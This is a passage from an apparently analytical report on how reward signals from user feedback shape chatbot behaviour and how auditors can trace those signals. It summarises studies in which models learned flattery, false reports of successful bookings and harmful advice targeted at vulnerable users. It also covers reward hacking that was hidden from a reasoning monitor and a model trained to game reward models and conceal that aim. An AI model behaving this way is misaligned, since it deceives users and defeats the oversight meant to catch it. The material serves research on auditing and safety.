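The gain in hearts was roughly proportional to the weight, but the side effects were not. More than half of the increase in goodbyes came with the first 0.1 of weight, and the moderate version already asked only about half as many follow-up questions. Han and colleagues recorded no visible reward hacking in that version because it didn't repeat its goodbyes as the aggressive one did. Still, a signal with 9% of the total weight had noticeably changed how the chatbot ended its answers. A regulator that capped the weight of user feedback could not assume that a small weight would have small effects.

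The moderate version's gain in hearts is less certain than the aggressive version's. Hearts are so rare that, even with a million prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the moderate version runs from about 0.7% to 19%, compared with 19% to 37% for the aggressive version. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but Meta assigned whole users to each version, and one user can write many prompts. The real intervals are probably wider, so chance might explain the moderate version's gain.

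Han and colleagues report helpfulness losses of 4% and 16%. Those percentages mean little, because the helpfulness model learned from pairs of answers and its scores have no natural zero. Adding five points to every score would turn the 16% loss into a 4% loss without changing any answers. Differences between scores are more informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer about 56% of the time, and a gap of 0.07 means about 52%. These figures are approximate because the published scores are averages over many prompts, but they suggest a noticeable but not drastic loss.

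The Love scores are also on an artificial scale. The reward model predicted an average 2.2% chance that a baseline answer would get a heart, far above the real rate of about 0.1%, probably because Meta had over-represented hearts in the training data. A disclosure that quoted these scores as probabilities would overstate how often users give hearts.

The drop in helpfulness is also surprising because Han and colleagues generally found that Love and helpfulness were positively correlated. They attribute the drop to a fixed optimization budget, in which training used for one objective is unavailable for the others. Adding one signal can therefore lower another even when the two are positively correlated.

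### Choosing a signal because it predicts retention

Before training, Han and colleagues compared how well three reactions predicted whether new users would stay. They counted users as staying if they were active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot, and they adjusted for how many prompts and image requests each user made on the first day. A rise of 10 percentage points in a user's first-day rate of hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same rise was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. If 30% of users would otherwise stay, 8% higher odds means about 31.6% would.

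Meta chose hearts partly because they predicted return visits, and partly because they were plentiful enough and clearly positive. None of the three rewards in the experiment measures retention, so Meta could truthfully have said that it did not reward the chatbot for bringing people back. But a developer that chooses whichever available signal best predicts return visits is indirectly rewarding engagement. The more signals it tries, the closer this comes to rewarding predicted return visits.

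Rewarding hearts is less closely connected to retention than rewarding retention directly, because correlation doesn't show that hearts make people return. People who already like a chatbot may both leave hearts and come back, and persuading others to leave more hearts might not keep them. Training on hearts could even reduce engagement, since the resulting chatbot asked fewer questions and said goodbye more often. Meta's published A/B results cover hearts but not retention, so they don't show whether training on hearts affects retention. Han and colleagues list retention among the signals to explore next.

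An outsider needs to know why the developer chose a signal and which alternatives it rejected. Meta's reasons were as revealing as the weights because they linked a friendly-looking heart reaction to a business measure.

### Gates, thresholds and schedules

Many recipes contain rules that no single weight can describe. One common rule is a gate, which makes one reward count only when another is high enough:

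$$r_{\text{gated}}(x, y) = r_1(x, y) \times \mathbf{1}\big[r_2(x, y) \ge t\big]$$

Here $r_1$ is the reward behind the gate, $r_2$ is the reward that controls the gate and $t$ is the threshold. The last factor is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. Liu and colleagues used a gate to solve their problem with answer length, giving the length reward only to correct answers. With their preferred training method, accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Changing the weights also had more predictable effects with the gate, and lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers.

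To fix the goodbyes, Han and colleagues similarly suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A goodbye could then earn the Love reward when the user was leaving, but not when the user had typed gibberish. Under this condition, a Love weight of 0.3 would mean something different from the 0.3 in Meta's experiment.

OpenAI published a gate of its own in August 2025. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how the company trained GPT-5 on safety-related prompts. One model scores an answer's helpfulness $h$ from 0 to 1, another scores its safety $s$ from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

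$$r = h \cdot s$$

Raising helpfulness by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the reward if the safety score is 1, 0.02 if it is 0.2, and nothing if it is 0. Helpfulness therefore has no fixed weight, but the formula is clear and fits on one line. OpenAI could have described the combination of its thumbs signal and its primary signal just as briefly.

Developers can also vary the rule from prompt to prompt. Xu and colleagues point out that a blend of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness may suit ordinary questions but produce risky answers to dangerous ones. Their method sorts prompts into tasks, each with its own reward model and automated judges. It discards answers that break a judge's rule or stray too far from the starting model, though it lets answers stray further in mathematics than in general chat. The recipe in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*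 (2026) normalises three rewards separately, then adds prompt-dependent gates and a veto against reward hacking. Readers can't judge any such rule without knowing how often it applies. For example, a safety threshold will rarely restrain a thumbs signal if 99% of answers pass it, but could matter more than any weight if half of them fail.

Readers also need to know when each reward was used. DeepSeek trained R1 for 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because it had found that using them for longer may lead to reward hacking. In those 400 steps, each general prompt came from either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset, and only the matching reward applied. The published formula adds the rewards for reasoning, general quality and consistent language without any weights. Someone who read only the formula would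 conclude that preferences counted as much as the other rewards throughout the stage, although they weren't used in the first 1,300 steps.

The KL penalty measures change from a reference model, which can also be replaced during training. In the first stage, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest version of the model every 400 steps. After each replacement, the penalty applies only to changes made since then. If training reached its optimum before every replacement, four rounds with $\beta$ at 0.8 would change the model as much as one round with $\beta$ at 0.2.

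### The minimum for a useful disclosure

A developer that wants its weights to be understood has to publish the items in the table for a named model version. After an incident such as the April 2025 update, it should also publish them for the previous version, because a claim that one signal weakened another is about the difference between the two versions. The last column shows how far Meta's paper on hearts meets this standard.

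| What to state | Why a weight is unclear without it | Meta's heart experiment |
|---|---|---|
| How the signals combine: as a sum, a product, through gates or on separate prompts | The same weight has different effects under each | Separate prompts and reward models |
| Each weight, what it multiplies and its share of the total | Weights may not add up to 1, and a new signal reduces the other shares | 0.7, 0.3 and 0 to 0.3, applied to whole objectives |
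| Any normalisation, and over which answers | It changes the scale of the scores | Selection by rank among four answers |
| The spread of each signal's scores for the same prompt, and the correlations between signals, at the start and end of training | A small weight on a widely varying signal can dominate | Average scores only; correlations described without figures |
| Gates and thresholds, and how often they apply | They can cancel a reward altogether | A safety objective, but no helpfulness gate on Love |
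| The size of the KL penalty, the model it refers to and when that model changes | They determine how far a given reward moves the chatbot | A penalty relative to the starting model; size not given |
| The number of training steps, and when each signal was active | A signal may apply for only part of training | About 10,000 steps; no separate schedule for Love |
| Why the developer chose each signal, and which ones it rejected | A harmless-looking signal may stand in for engagement | Availability, clear sentiment and a link to retention; compared with thumbs-up and thumbs-down |

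## Predicting behaviour from a disclosed reward signal

If OpenAI published every item in that table for the April 2025 update, an outsider would know how strongly thumbs ratings counted but would still have to work out how they changed the chatbot's behaviour. That depends on which answers people approve of and how far training exaggerates their preferences. Researchers have studied both, though mostly with annotators, questionnaires or simulated users instead of thumbs ratings from real users.

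### What people approve of

In an early study of human preference data, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that people were more likely to prefer an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests two reasons. A rater may like an answer for being supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistaken belief and pick the answer that repeats it. If shared mistakes matter much, ratings should favour agreement most when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as users do when they click thumbs up or down. Schulman suspected something similar, but Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and did not test it.

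*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) comes closer to the case of a user with a personal problem. In two of its studies, participants dealt with a conflict with another person and received answers from either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those given the sycophantic model rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also less willing to repair the conflict. An exploratory analysis found that the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view, which may be part of the reason.

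These ratings came from a questionnaire, and the few people who click thumbs may judge answers differently. But the result on returning suggests that a reward for return visits might favour many of the same answers as a reward for thumbs-up clicks.

### Training on simulated thumbs

People's approval of sycophantic answers doesn't show what a model will learn from that approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot from Meta, on thumbs ratings from simulated users. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs of answers. In each round, a second language model played the user in conversations with the chatbot and rated its answers, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the best-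 and worst-rated conversations. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising.

The experiment had about 128,000 possible opening situations, in four settings. The chatbot learned something harmful in each of them:

- When users of a therapy chatbot wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, it learned to encourage them.
- When a booking tool failed out of the user's sight, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.
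- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with their views, however extreme.

In the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues then made only some users reward harmful encouragement. The background information described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the chatbot learned to give it to them while giving everyone else ordinary advice. It still did so when the researchers removed the explicit statement that these users were gullible.

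An outsider could easily miss such behaviour. On two public sycophancy tests and a toxicity test, the trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original. When 2% of users rewarded harm, the scores did not differ. Someone who had predicted more sycophancy and checked with a standard test would have wrongly concluded that the training had done no damage.

Safeguards also made the outcome harder to predict. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. In the booking setting, the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began discouraging users from making them. A reader therefore could not assume that a developer's disclosed feedback filter had solved the problem.

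The study shows that training on approval can produce harmful behaviour, but not how often this would happen in a real product. The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, and they concede that the feedback in the smoking setting was unrealistic. Thumbs were also the only reward in the basic experiment, while OpenAI combined its thumbs signal with others. The harmful behaviour also appeared in a second family of models, Google's Gemma 2, at sizes up to 27 billion parameters, so it was not limited to one small model.

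### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira and colleagues derived a condition for reinforcement learning to amplify sycophancy. They consider a prompt in which the user reveals a false belief, and divide the model's possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that don't. Let $p$ be the probability of an endorsing answer before reinforcement learning. As before, $r$ is an answer's reward and $\beta$ is the size of the KL penalty. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the endorsing answers and $m_0$ the average over the others, with each answer weighted by how often the starting model writes it.

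Training to the optimum multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The new probability of endorsing the belief is therefore

$$p_{\text{new}} = \frac{p\, m_1}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

and the change is

$$p_{\text{new}} - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\, m_1 + (1-p)\, m_0}$$

Sycophancy on this prompt rises exactly when $m_1$ is greater than $m_0$. If the penalty is large, so that training changes the model only slightly, $e^{r/\beta}$ is close to $1 + r/\beta$, and sycophancy rises if endorsing answers earn a higher reward on average than other answers.

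With a smaller penalty, average rewards can give the wrong prediction. Suppose the model endorses the user's mistake 20% of the time. Every correcting answer scores 1. Nine in ten endorsing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 4, so endorsing answers average 0.4. If $\beta$ is 4, training lowers the rate of endorsement from 20% to 18.6%, as the averages suggest. If $\beta$ is 1, training raises it to 36.9%, because the exponential gives so much weight to the rare high score. A developer that published average rewards for flattering and candid answers could therefore lead readers to predict less sycophancy when training would increase it.

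The result so far holds for any reward, including one derived from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap back to the ratings, but only where people compare two answers. They average the log-odds that people prefer an endorsing answer to a correcting one across all such pairs. If the reward model fits the preferences perfectly, endorsing answers receive a higher reward on average exactly when this average is positive.

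An outsider who learns only that raters "slightly preferred" agreement, or even how often they chose it, cannot be sure which way the reward leans. If people choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and 2% of the time in the tenth, that answer wins 54% of comparisons overall. But its average log-odds are slightly negative, because the rare strong objections outweigh the many mild preferences.

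The proofs assume unlimited rating data and training that reaches the optimum, neither of which holds in real training. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested the prediction on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each prompt and picked the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsing answers had scored higher on average and fell on the rest.

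The researchers measured the reward gap on answers from a different model, so the direction of the effect carried over between models. This is encouraging for outside auditors, who could score matched answers with a developer's thumbs reward model without running the chatbot trained with it. But the test used ordinary public reward models, and a reward model trained on clicks might score endorsement higher on many more prompts or on fewer.

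Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

In the example with $\beta$ at 1, the penalty is 0.85, which brings the rate of endorsement back to exactly 20%. This penalty provably changes the trained model's behaviour less than any other way to stop training from increasing sycophancy. It does not remove sycophancy that was present before this training. It also requires a reliable detector of endorsement, which is hard to build because people often imply their beliefs and a chatbot can support them by omission.

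The proposed penalty has not been tested, but Papadatos and Freedman earlier reduced sycophancy by subtracting a similar signal when choosing among several answers. OpenAI's sycophancy score for GPT-5 may work similarly. If it does, a forecast based only on the thumbs signal could be wrong because another reward cancels that signal's effect.

### Feedback that reports real failures

Users also click thumbs-down or complain because an answer was bad, so a forecast that listed only the harms thumbs might cause would be one-sided. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examined feedback given within conversations and found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer. This supports OpenAI's argument that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

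Using complaints to improve models was harder. Training on them improved results on MTBench, a test of conversational ability, but not on a more difficult benchmark. The researchers also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers using the complaint. The rewritten answers were not necessarily better than those the stronger model produced without the complaint, so in these cases the complaint may have given it little new information. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims the opposite in its title. If that is right, a developer that gave up user feedback would lose information it could not replace with another model's judgement.

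Prediction is difficult partly because the ratings are noisy. When many ratings have little to do with the answers they are attached to, the reward model gives competing answers more similar scores, so a given weight on the signal has less effect. More data can average out these random errors but not a consistent preference for agreement.

Training on a rating can also make a chatbot worse even when the rating reflects a real failure. In the booking experiment, simulated users tended to react badly when the chatbot admitted that the booking had gone wrong. They had good reason to be unhappy, but the tool was at fault, and training on their ratings discouraged the admission. Using only thumbs-down ratings would not have prevented this. A developer can avoid the problem by using complaints to find faults and deciding separately what a good answer would be, as OpenAI does when it tests new models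 on conversations that users flagged for errors.

### Predictions that could fail

The table gives six predictions, one of them an improvement, for when a developer discloses that thumbs ratings are a direct reward in reinforcement learning. For most of them, the best comparison is between the released model and one trained from the same starting point on the same prompts for the same number of steps, but with the thumbs weight set to zero. Meta's baseline in the heart experiment was a model of this kind.

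| Prediction | Basis | Measurement | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More endorsement of users' false beliefs, especially in emotional and moral conversations | Shapira and colleagues; Bhattacharjee and colleagues | The same questions with and without a stated belief, sorted by topic; share of answers that endorse the mistake | Twin without thumbs |
| Less attention to the other person in advice about conflicts | *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* | Share of answers that raise the other person's point of view | Twin without thumbs |
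| Fewer clarifying questions | Meta's two papers on user signals | Deliberately ambiguous requests; share of answers that ask before attempting the task | Twin without thumbs, and one with half the weight |
| More false reports of success | Williams and colleagues | Tasks with a tool that always fails; share of answers that admit it | Twin without thumbs, and one trained on thumbs-up only |
| Worse advice for users who seem dependent on the chatbot | Williams and colleagues | Pairs of conversations that differ only in the user's background; difference in harmful encouragement | Twin without thumbs, given the same pairs |
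| Fewer of the faults that users complain about | *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* | New prompts similar to those that drew a thumbs-down, graded by people who don't know which model answered | Twin without thumbs |

The prediction about clarifying questions is the least certain. Meta's chatbot asked roughly half as many follow-up questions after training on hearts, but follow-up questions that keep a chat going differ from questions that clarify what the user wants. Cursor's coding model learned to ask too many questions when its reward penalized risky edits. The prediction for thumbs ratings depends on whether users tend to leave a clarifying question unrated or give it a thumbs down, which a developer could report from its logs.

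Most outsiders will not have a twin model that differs only in the thumbs-up/thumbs-down signal, and the release before an update is a poor substitute. GPT-4o's March and April versions also differed in other ways, so a rise in sycophancy between them would fit the prediction but would not show that the signal caused it. A developer could compare the twin models itself and publish the results, or let an auditor do so.

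The test also has to be large enough to detect small changes. Detecting a rise in endorsement from 10% to 12% takes about 3,800 prompts per model, for an 80% chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. An overall average is a particularly poor way to detect behaviour that targets a small group of users. If 2% of users seem dependent, and harmful encouragement rises from none to half of the answers they receive, the average for all users rises by only one percentage point. A tester who writes 500 conversations in which the user seems dependent would almost certainly detect the increase.

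Writing the predictions down before testing also matters, because a chatbot has many measurable habits, and after any update some will have changed in ways that could be attributed to user feedback even if it wasn't the cause.

### Why the same reward can produce different behaviour

Even with a complete description of the reward, some forecasts would be wrong, because the prompts can determine what a model learns from it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. Except in a control condition, each prompt included a suggestion from another person, and the researchers varied how often it was right, from 10% to 90% of the time. They trained three models for 100 steps under each condition, varying only the random choices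 made during training.

The researchers then gave the models 512 new questions with wrong suggestions. When suggestions had been right 10% or 25% of the time in training, changing the suggestion had almost no effect on the answers. When they had been right 75% or 90% of the time, two of the three models followed nearly every wrong suggestion. At 50%, one of the three did. None of these models was rewarded for agreeing, but training strengthened agreement when it coincided with correct answers often enough.

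In the experiment, a reader who knew the exact reward but not how often the suggestions were right could not have predicted whether the model would become sycophantic. Even knowing both, the reader would have been wrong about some of the models, because models trained the same way gave opposite results. The task was artificial and the model tiny, so chance may matter less in a large commercial training run, but neither OpenAI nor Meta has published repeated runs that would show how much it matters.

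Soubki and colleagues describe such changes with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. For a trait that can be read from the answers themselves, it reduces to

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

Here $s$ measures the trait in an answer, $T$ is its average level, and $\omega$ is the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If half the answers are sycophantic, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8, the covariance is 0.1 and the rate rises from 50% to 60%. In the arithmetic experiment, totals calculated this way came within 0.016 of the measured change, averaged over the three models. But $\omega$ is known only after the step, so the equation accounts for a past change and, as the researchers acknowledge, does not forecast the next one.

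The resulting behaviour also depends on the starting model. In the earlier example with $\beta$ at 1, a model that endorsed the user's mistake 20% of the time rose to 36.9%. With the same rewards, a model that started at 1% would reach only 2.3%. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which a model's habits before reinforcement learning influence which ones take over. Two developers could therefore disclose identical thumbs rewards and end up with chatbots that differ greatly in sycophancy.

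In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) gives an extreme example of one reward setup producing different behaviours. A small model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, and these scores were used as its reward. All 60 training runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but some of the resulting models claimed to have feelings, one kind wrote strings of hyphenated words, and another praised its own answer as worthy of full marks. The reward changed whenever the model did, so small early differences could reinforce themselves. A fixed reward model trained on thumbs ratings would probably give more consistent results. But a developer that keeps retraining on new ratings has a milder version of the same loop, because each new chatbot influences the ratings that train its successor.

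Findings from one developer's model may not hold for another's. The safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that reward-seeking, in which a model aims at whatever its grader rewards instead of the intended task, increased during reinforcement learning on OpenAI's o3. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate this on OLMo 3 and did not find the effect. This was one attempt, made during a training course, and it doesn't refute the original finding, but it suggests caution about predicting GPT-4o's behaviour from experiments on Llama.

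Longer and more varied training also makes behaviour harder to predict. In the simulated-thumbs experiments, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training continued, so a forecast for an early version might badly understate the harm from a later one. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader earns reward on every kind of task, while a trick that works on only one kind earns little overall. Flattery could have a similar advantage under a thumbs reward, because a chatbot can flatter in almost any conversation.

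Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to state such arguments in common terms. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models.

For a user-feedback signal, this kind of decomposition could help separate the pressure towards sycophancy that comes from thumbs ratings from the pressure that comes from other rewards or the choice of prompts. Outsiders can't do this from a list of weights. They would need sample answers and their rewards from several points in the training run, or a developer willing to make and publish the measurements. Soubki and colleagues recommend that developers track unwanted traits throughout training anyway, instead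 of testing only the finished model.

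## Tracing an observed behaviour back to a reward signal

Outsiders more often start with an odd habit they have noticed in a chatbot and want to know whether a reward signal caused it. This is harder than forecasting the effects of a known reward, because the habit could also come from the fine-tuning examples, the system prompt or the pre-training text. The most detailed public investigation of this kind is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026), which explains why ChatGPT kept bringing up goblins. An outsider could have carried out only the first part of that investigation.

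### How OpenAI traced the goblins

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. Since the launch, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%.

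An outsider with ordinary access to both versions could have made a similar check by giving each the same prompts and counting the words, but would have had to think of counting "goblin". Detecting a change in the use of a rare word also takes a large sample. OpenAI published only the percentage increase, but if "goblin" rose from 2 to 5.5 mentions in every 10,000 answers, for example, a test would need about 48,000 answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

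The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked for where they clustered. ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere. Only OpenAI knows how many responses each personality produces, but any user could have asked the same questions with Nerdy on and off, and would probably have found a large difference in how often goblins appeared.

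This clustering might have come from Nerdy's system prompt alone, rather than from training, because the prompt included instructions to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. An outsider with a copy of the prompt could have tested this by giving it to an older model. If the older model followed the prompt without mentioning goblins, the prompt alone could not explain them, and later training must have changed how the model responded to it. OpenAI suspected its personality training because mentions of goblins had increased from one release to the next.

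OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to examine answers that the model had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, it tended to score the answers containing either word higher. An outsider would not have had the evidence to repeat this step, which requires the training answers with a separate score from each reward signal, or a way to score new answers with the same signals.

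The 76.2% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI did not state how many datasets it had audited or how much higher the scores were. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 of them favouring the creatures. With 21 datasets, if the reward favoured neither kind of answer, 16 or more would still favour the creatures by chance about 1.3% of the time. OpenAI also singled out this reward after looking at others, which makes a fluke more likely. The answers with goblins may also have been more playful in general. In that case, the reward favoured playfulness, as OpenAI intended, and scored the goblin answers higher because they were more playful.

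OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since it had applied the reward only when the prompt was present. It tracked goblin mentions during training and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. The company concluded that the habit had transferred. If mentions had doubled in both conditions, Nerdy answers would still have gained many more goblins. An outsider would need answers from several points in the training run to see this pattern. Public releases allowed only a rough comparison, in which GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

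The last step was to search the fine-tuning data. The reward had made playful answers more likely, and some of those answers contained goblins. OpenAI then used answers written by the model as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model even more likely to use the word. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It later found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons too, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. This was technically the easiest step, because anyone can search text for a word, but it requires access to the data.

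The loop matters beyond the goblin case because a reward can keep influencing models after the developer has removed it, through answers it once favoured. If OpenAI reused answers from the sycophantic GPT-4o as fine-tuning examples, dropping the thumbs signal would not have removed all of its effects. A list of the rewards used to train a current model would not reveal this influence unless it also included the sources of the fine-tuning examples.

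### How strong the goblin evidence is

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. It had begun training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, so it added an instruction to Codex as a stopgap. This instruction became public before OpenAI's explanation did. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that OpenAI had posted Codex's prompt on GitHub earlier that week, and that it contained the instruction twice: never mention goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI then published a command that runs Codex without the instruction. Anyone can use it to measure how much the instruction suppresses the habit, but not to determine what caused it.

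The strongest test would be to retrain the model without the Nerdy reward and count how often it mentions goblins. OpenAI reported no such experiment. It removed the reward and filtered the data together, so even if a later model never mentioned goblins, it would be unclear which change had worked. Mentions dropped in GPT-5.4 Thinking when OpenAI retired Nerdy, but withdrawing a playful system prompt would have reduced them whether or not a reward had caused the habit.

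Even so, this is much better evidence than OpenAI offered about GPT-4o, where it named a thumbs signal but published no measurement of its effect. For the goblins, OpenAI identified a particular reward, explained its purpose and when it applied, and compared its scores for answers with and without the habit. OpenAI gave no weights in either case. Finding out which reward favours a habit doesn't require a weight, but without the weight and the size of the score difference, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate whether the Nerdy reward was strong enough to account for the whole rise.

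OpenAI could apply the same method to the April 2025 update, if it kept the records. It would sort the training answers to each prompt into flattering and candid ones, then compare their scores on the thumbs signal and on the primary reward signal. This would show, without any retraining, whether the thumbs signal scored flattering answers higher and whether the primary signal scored them lower. The sorting would take more care than it did for goblins, which a program can count, because someone would have to decide which answers are flattering.

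### Google's misapplied penalty

The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run in which Google mistakenly also applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the reasoning that the model wrote before answering. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, the model used 61% less of the vocabulary associated with reward hacking, but signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of its hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

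If the 26% rise applies to the same hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent hacks grew from about 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working.

Google also had a comparison run, which OpenAI's goblin report lacks. In that similar run, the model's reasoning was no longer an input to the penalty, and its mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less. It is weaker evidence about the 26% rise, because the quoted passage doesn't give the number of hacks in the comparison run, and hacking may have increased there too. An outsider checking this would have needed the model's reasoning from throughout both runs and a way to recognise hacks that the model didn't mention.

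### What auditors can find from chat and from training data

OpenAI and Google already knew what their rewards were for. Anthropic tested whether people without that knowledge could work backwards from a model's behaviour. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, then asked four teams who had not been told about the objective to investigate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

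*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic trained the objective into its model and how the replication did so with Llama 3.3 70B, whose parameters anyone can download. First, the researchers trained the model on documents, generated for the experiment, that described 52 biases of reward models. According to the documents, reward models gave higher scores to answers with features such as film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and encouragement to vote. The researchers then trained the model to act on most of these biases. Anthropic used example answers and reinforcement learning for this, while the replication used pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. Finally, the researchers tried to make the model admit to the objective and trained it not to.

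The researchers left five biases out of the second stage, and the replicated model learned to exploit those too. It had apparently acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, which produced its film recommendations and stray decimals. Someone chatting with it could have noticed dozens of seemingly unrelated quirks without guessing that they had one cause.

The human teams could play only once, because afterwards they knew the answer, so Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. An agent could chat with the model, search its training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent solved the puzzle 13% of the time. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their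 findings, which raised the rate to 42%. The data search and the interpretability tools were key to solving the puzzle.

In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues could easily get the model to reveal its objective in chat before the concealment training, but almost never after it. They also tried two indirect methods, asking the model to write the user's next message and to complete a third-person description of "the assistant". In Anthropic's original experiment, these had revealed information about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of attempts, respectively, but in the replication they essentially failed. One internal feature of the model became active whenever the model exploited any of several biases, and also when it processed the documents describing them. This might have helped an auditor connect the biases, but the researchers did not test it with a team of auditors.

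These results favour access to training data, but the experiment probably overstates how much that access would ordinarily help. Anthropic's training data included documents describing the biases, so an auditor who searched for the right thing could find an explanation. A developer's thumbs-up and thumbs-down data contains only clicks and conversations, with no document stating that the reward model favours flattery. An auditor would have to discover the pattern by comparing the rated answers, much as Codex compared answers with and without goblins. Asking the model about its biases would also be less useful, because the experimental model had read about the biases that shaped it, while a chatbot trained on user ratings may know nothing about its own reward and can only guess.

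*AuditBench*, the 2026 follow-up, tested chat more broadly. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to admit to it. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified its behaviour 35.5% of the time, with ten guesses allowed per attempt. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied openings, which the audited model then continued as plain text. Tools that examined the models' internals did worse than this one.

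The success rate depended greatly on the behaviour:

- Agents reliably found flattery, attempts to form an emotional bond and self-promotion by chatting, because these appeared in ordinary answers.
- They recognised a model that deferred to users even when the users were wrong in only 17 of 64 attempts. With summaries of ready-made test conversations, the number rose to 41.
- With the same kind of summaries, they mistook a model that became more and more peppy during a conversation for a sycophantic one, although the summaries described the rising enthusiasm directly.

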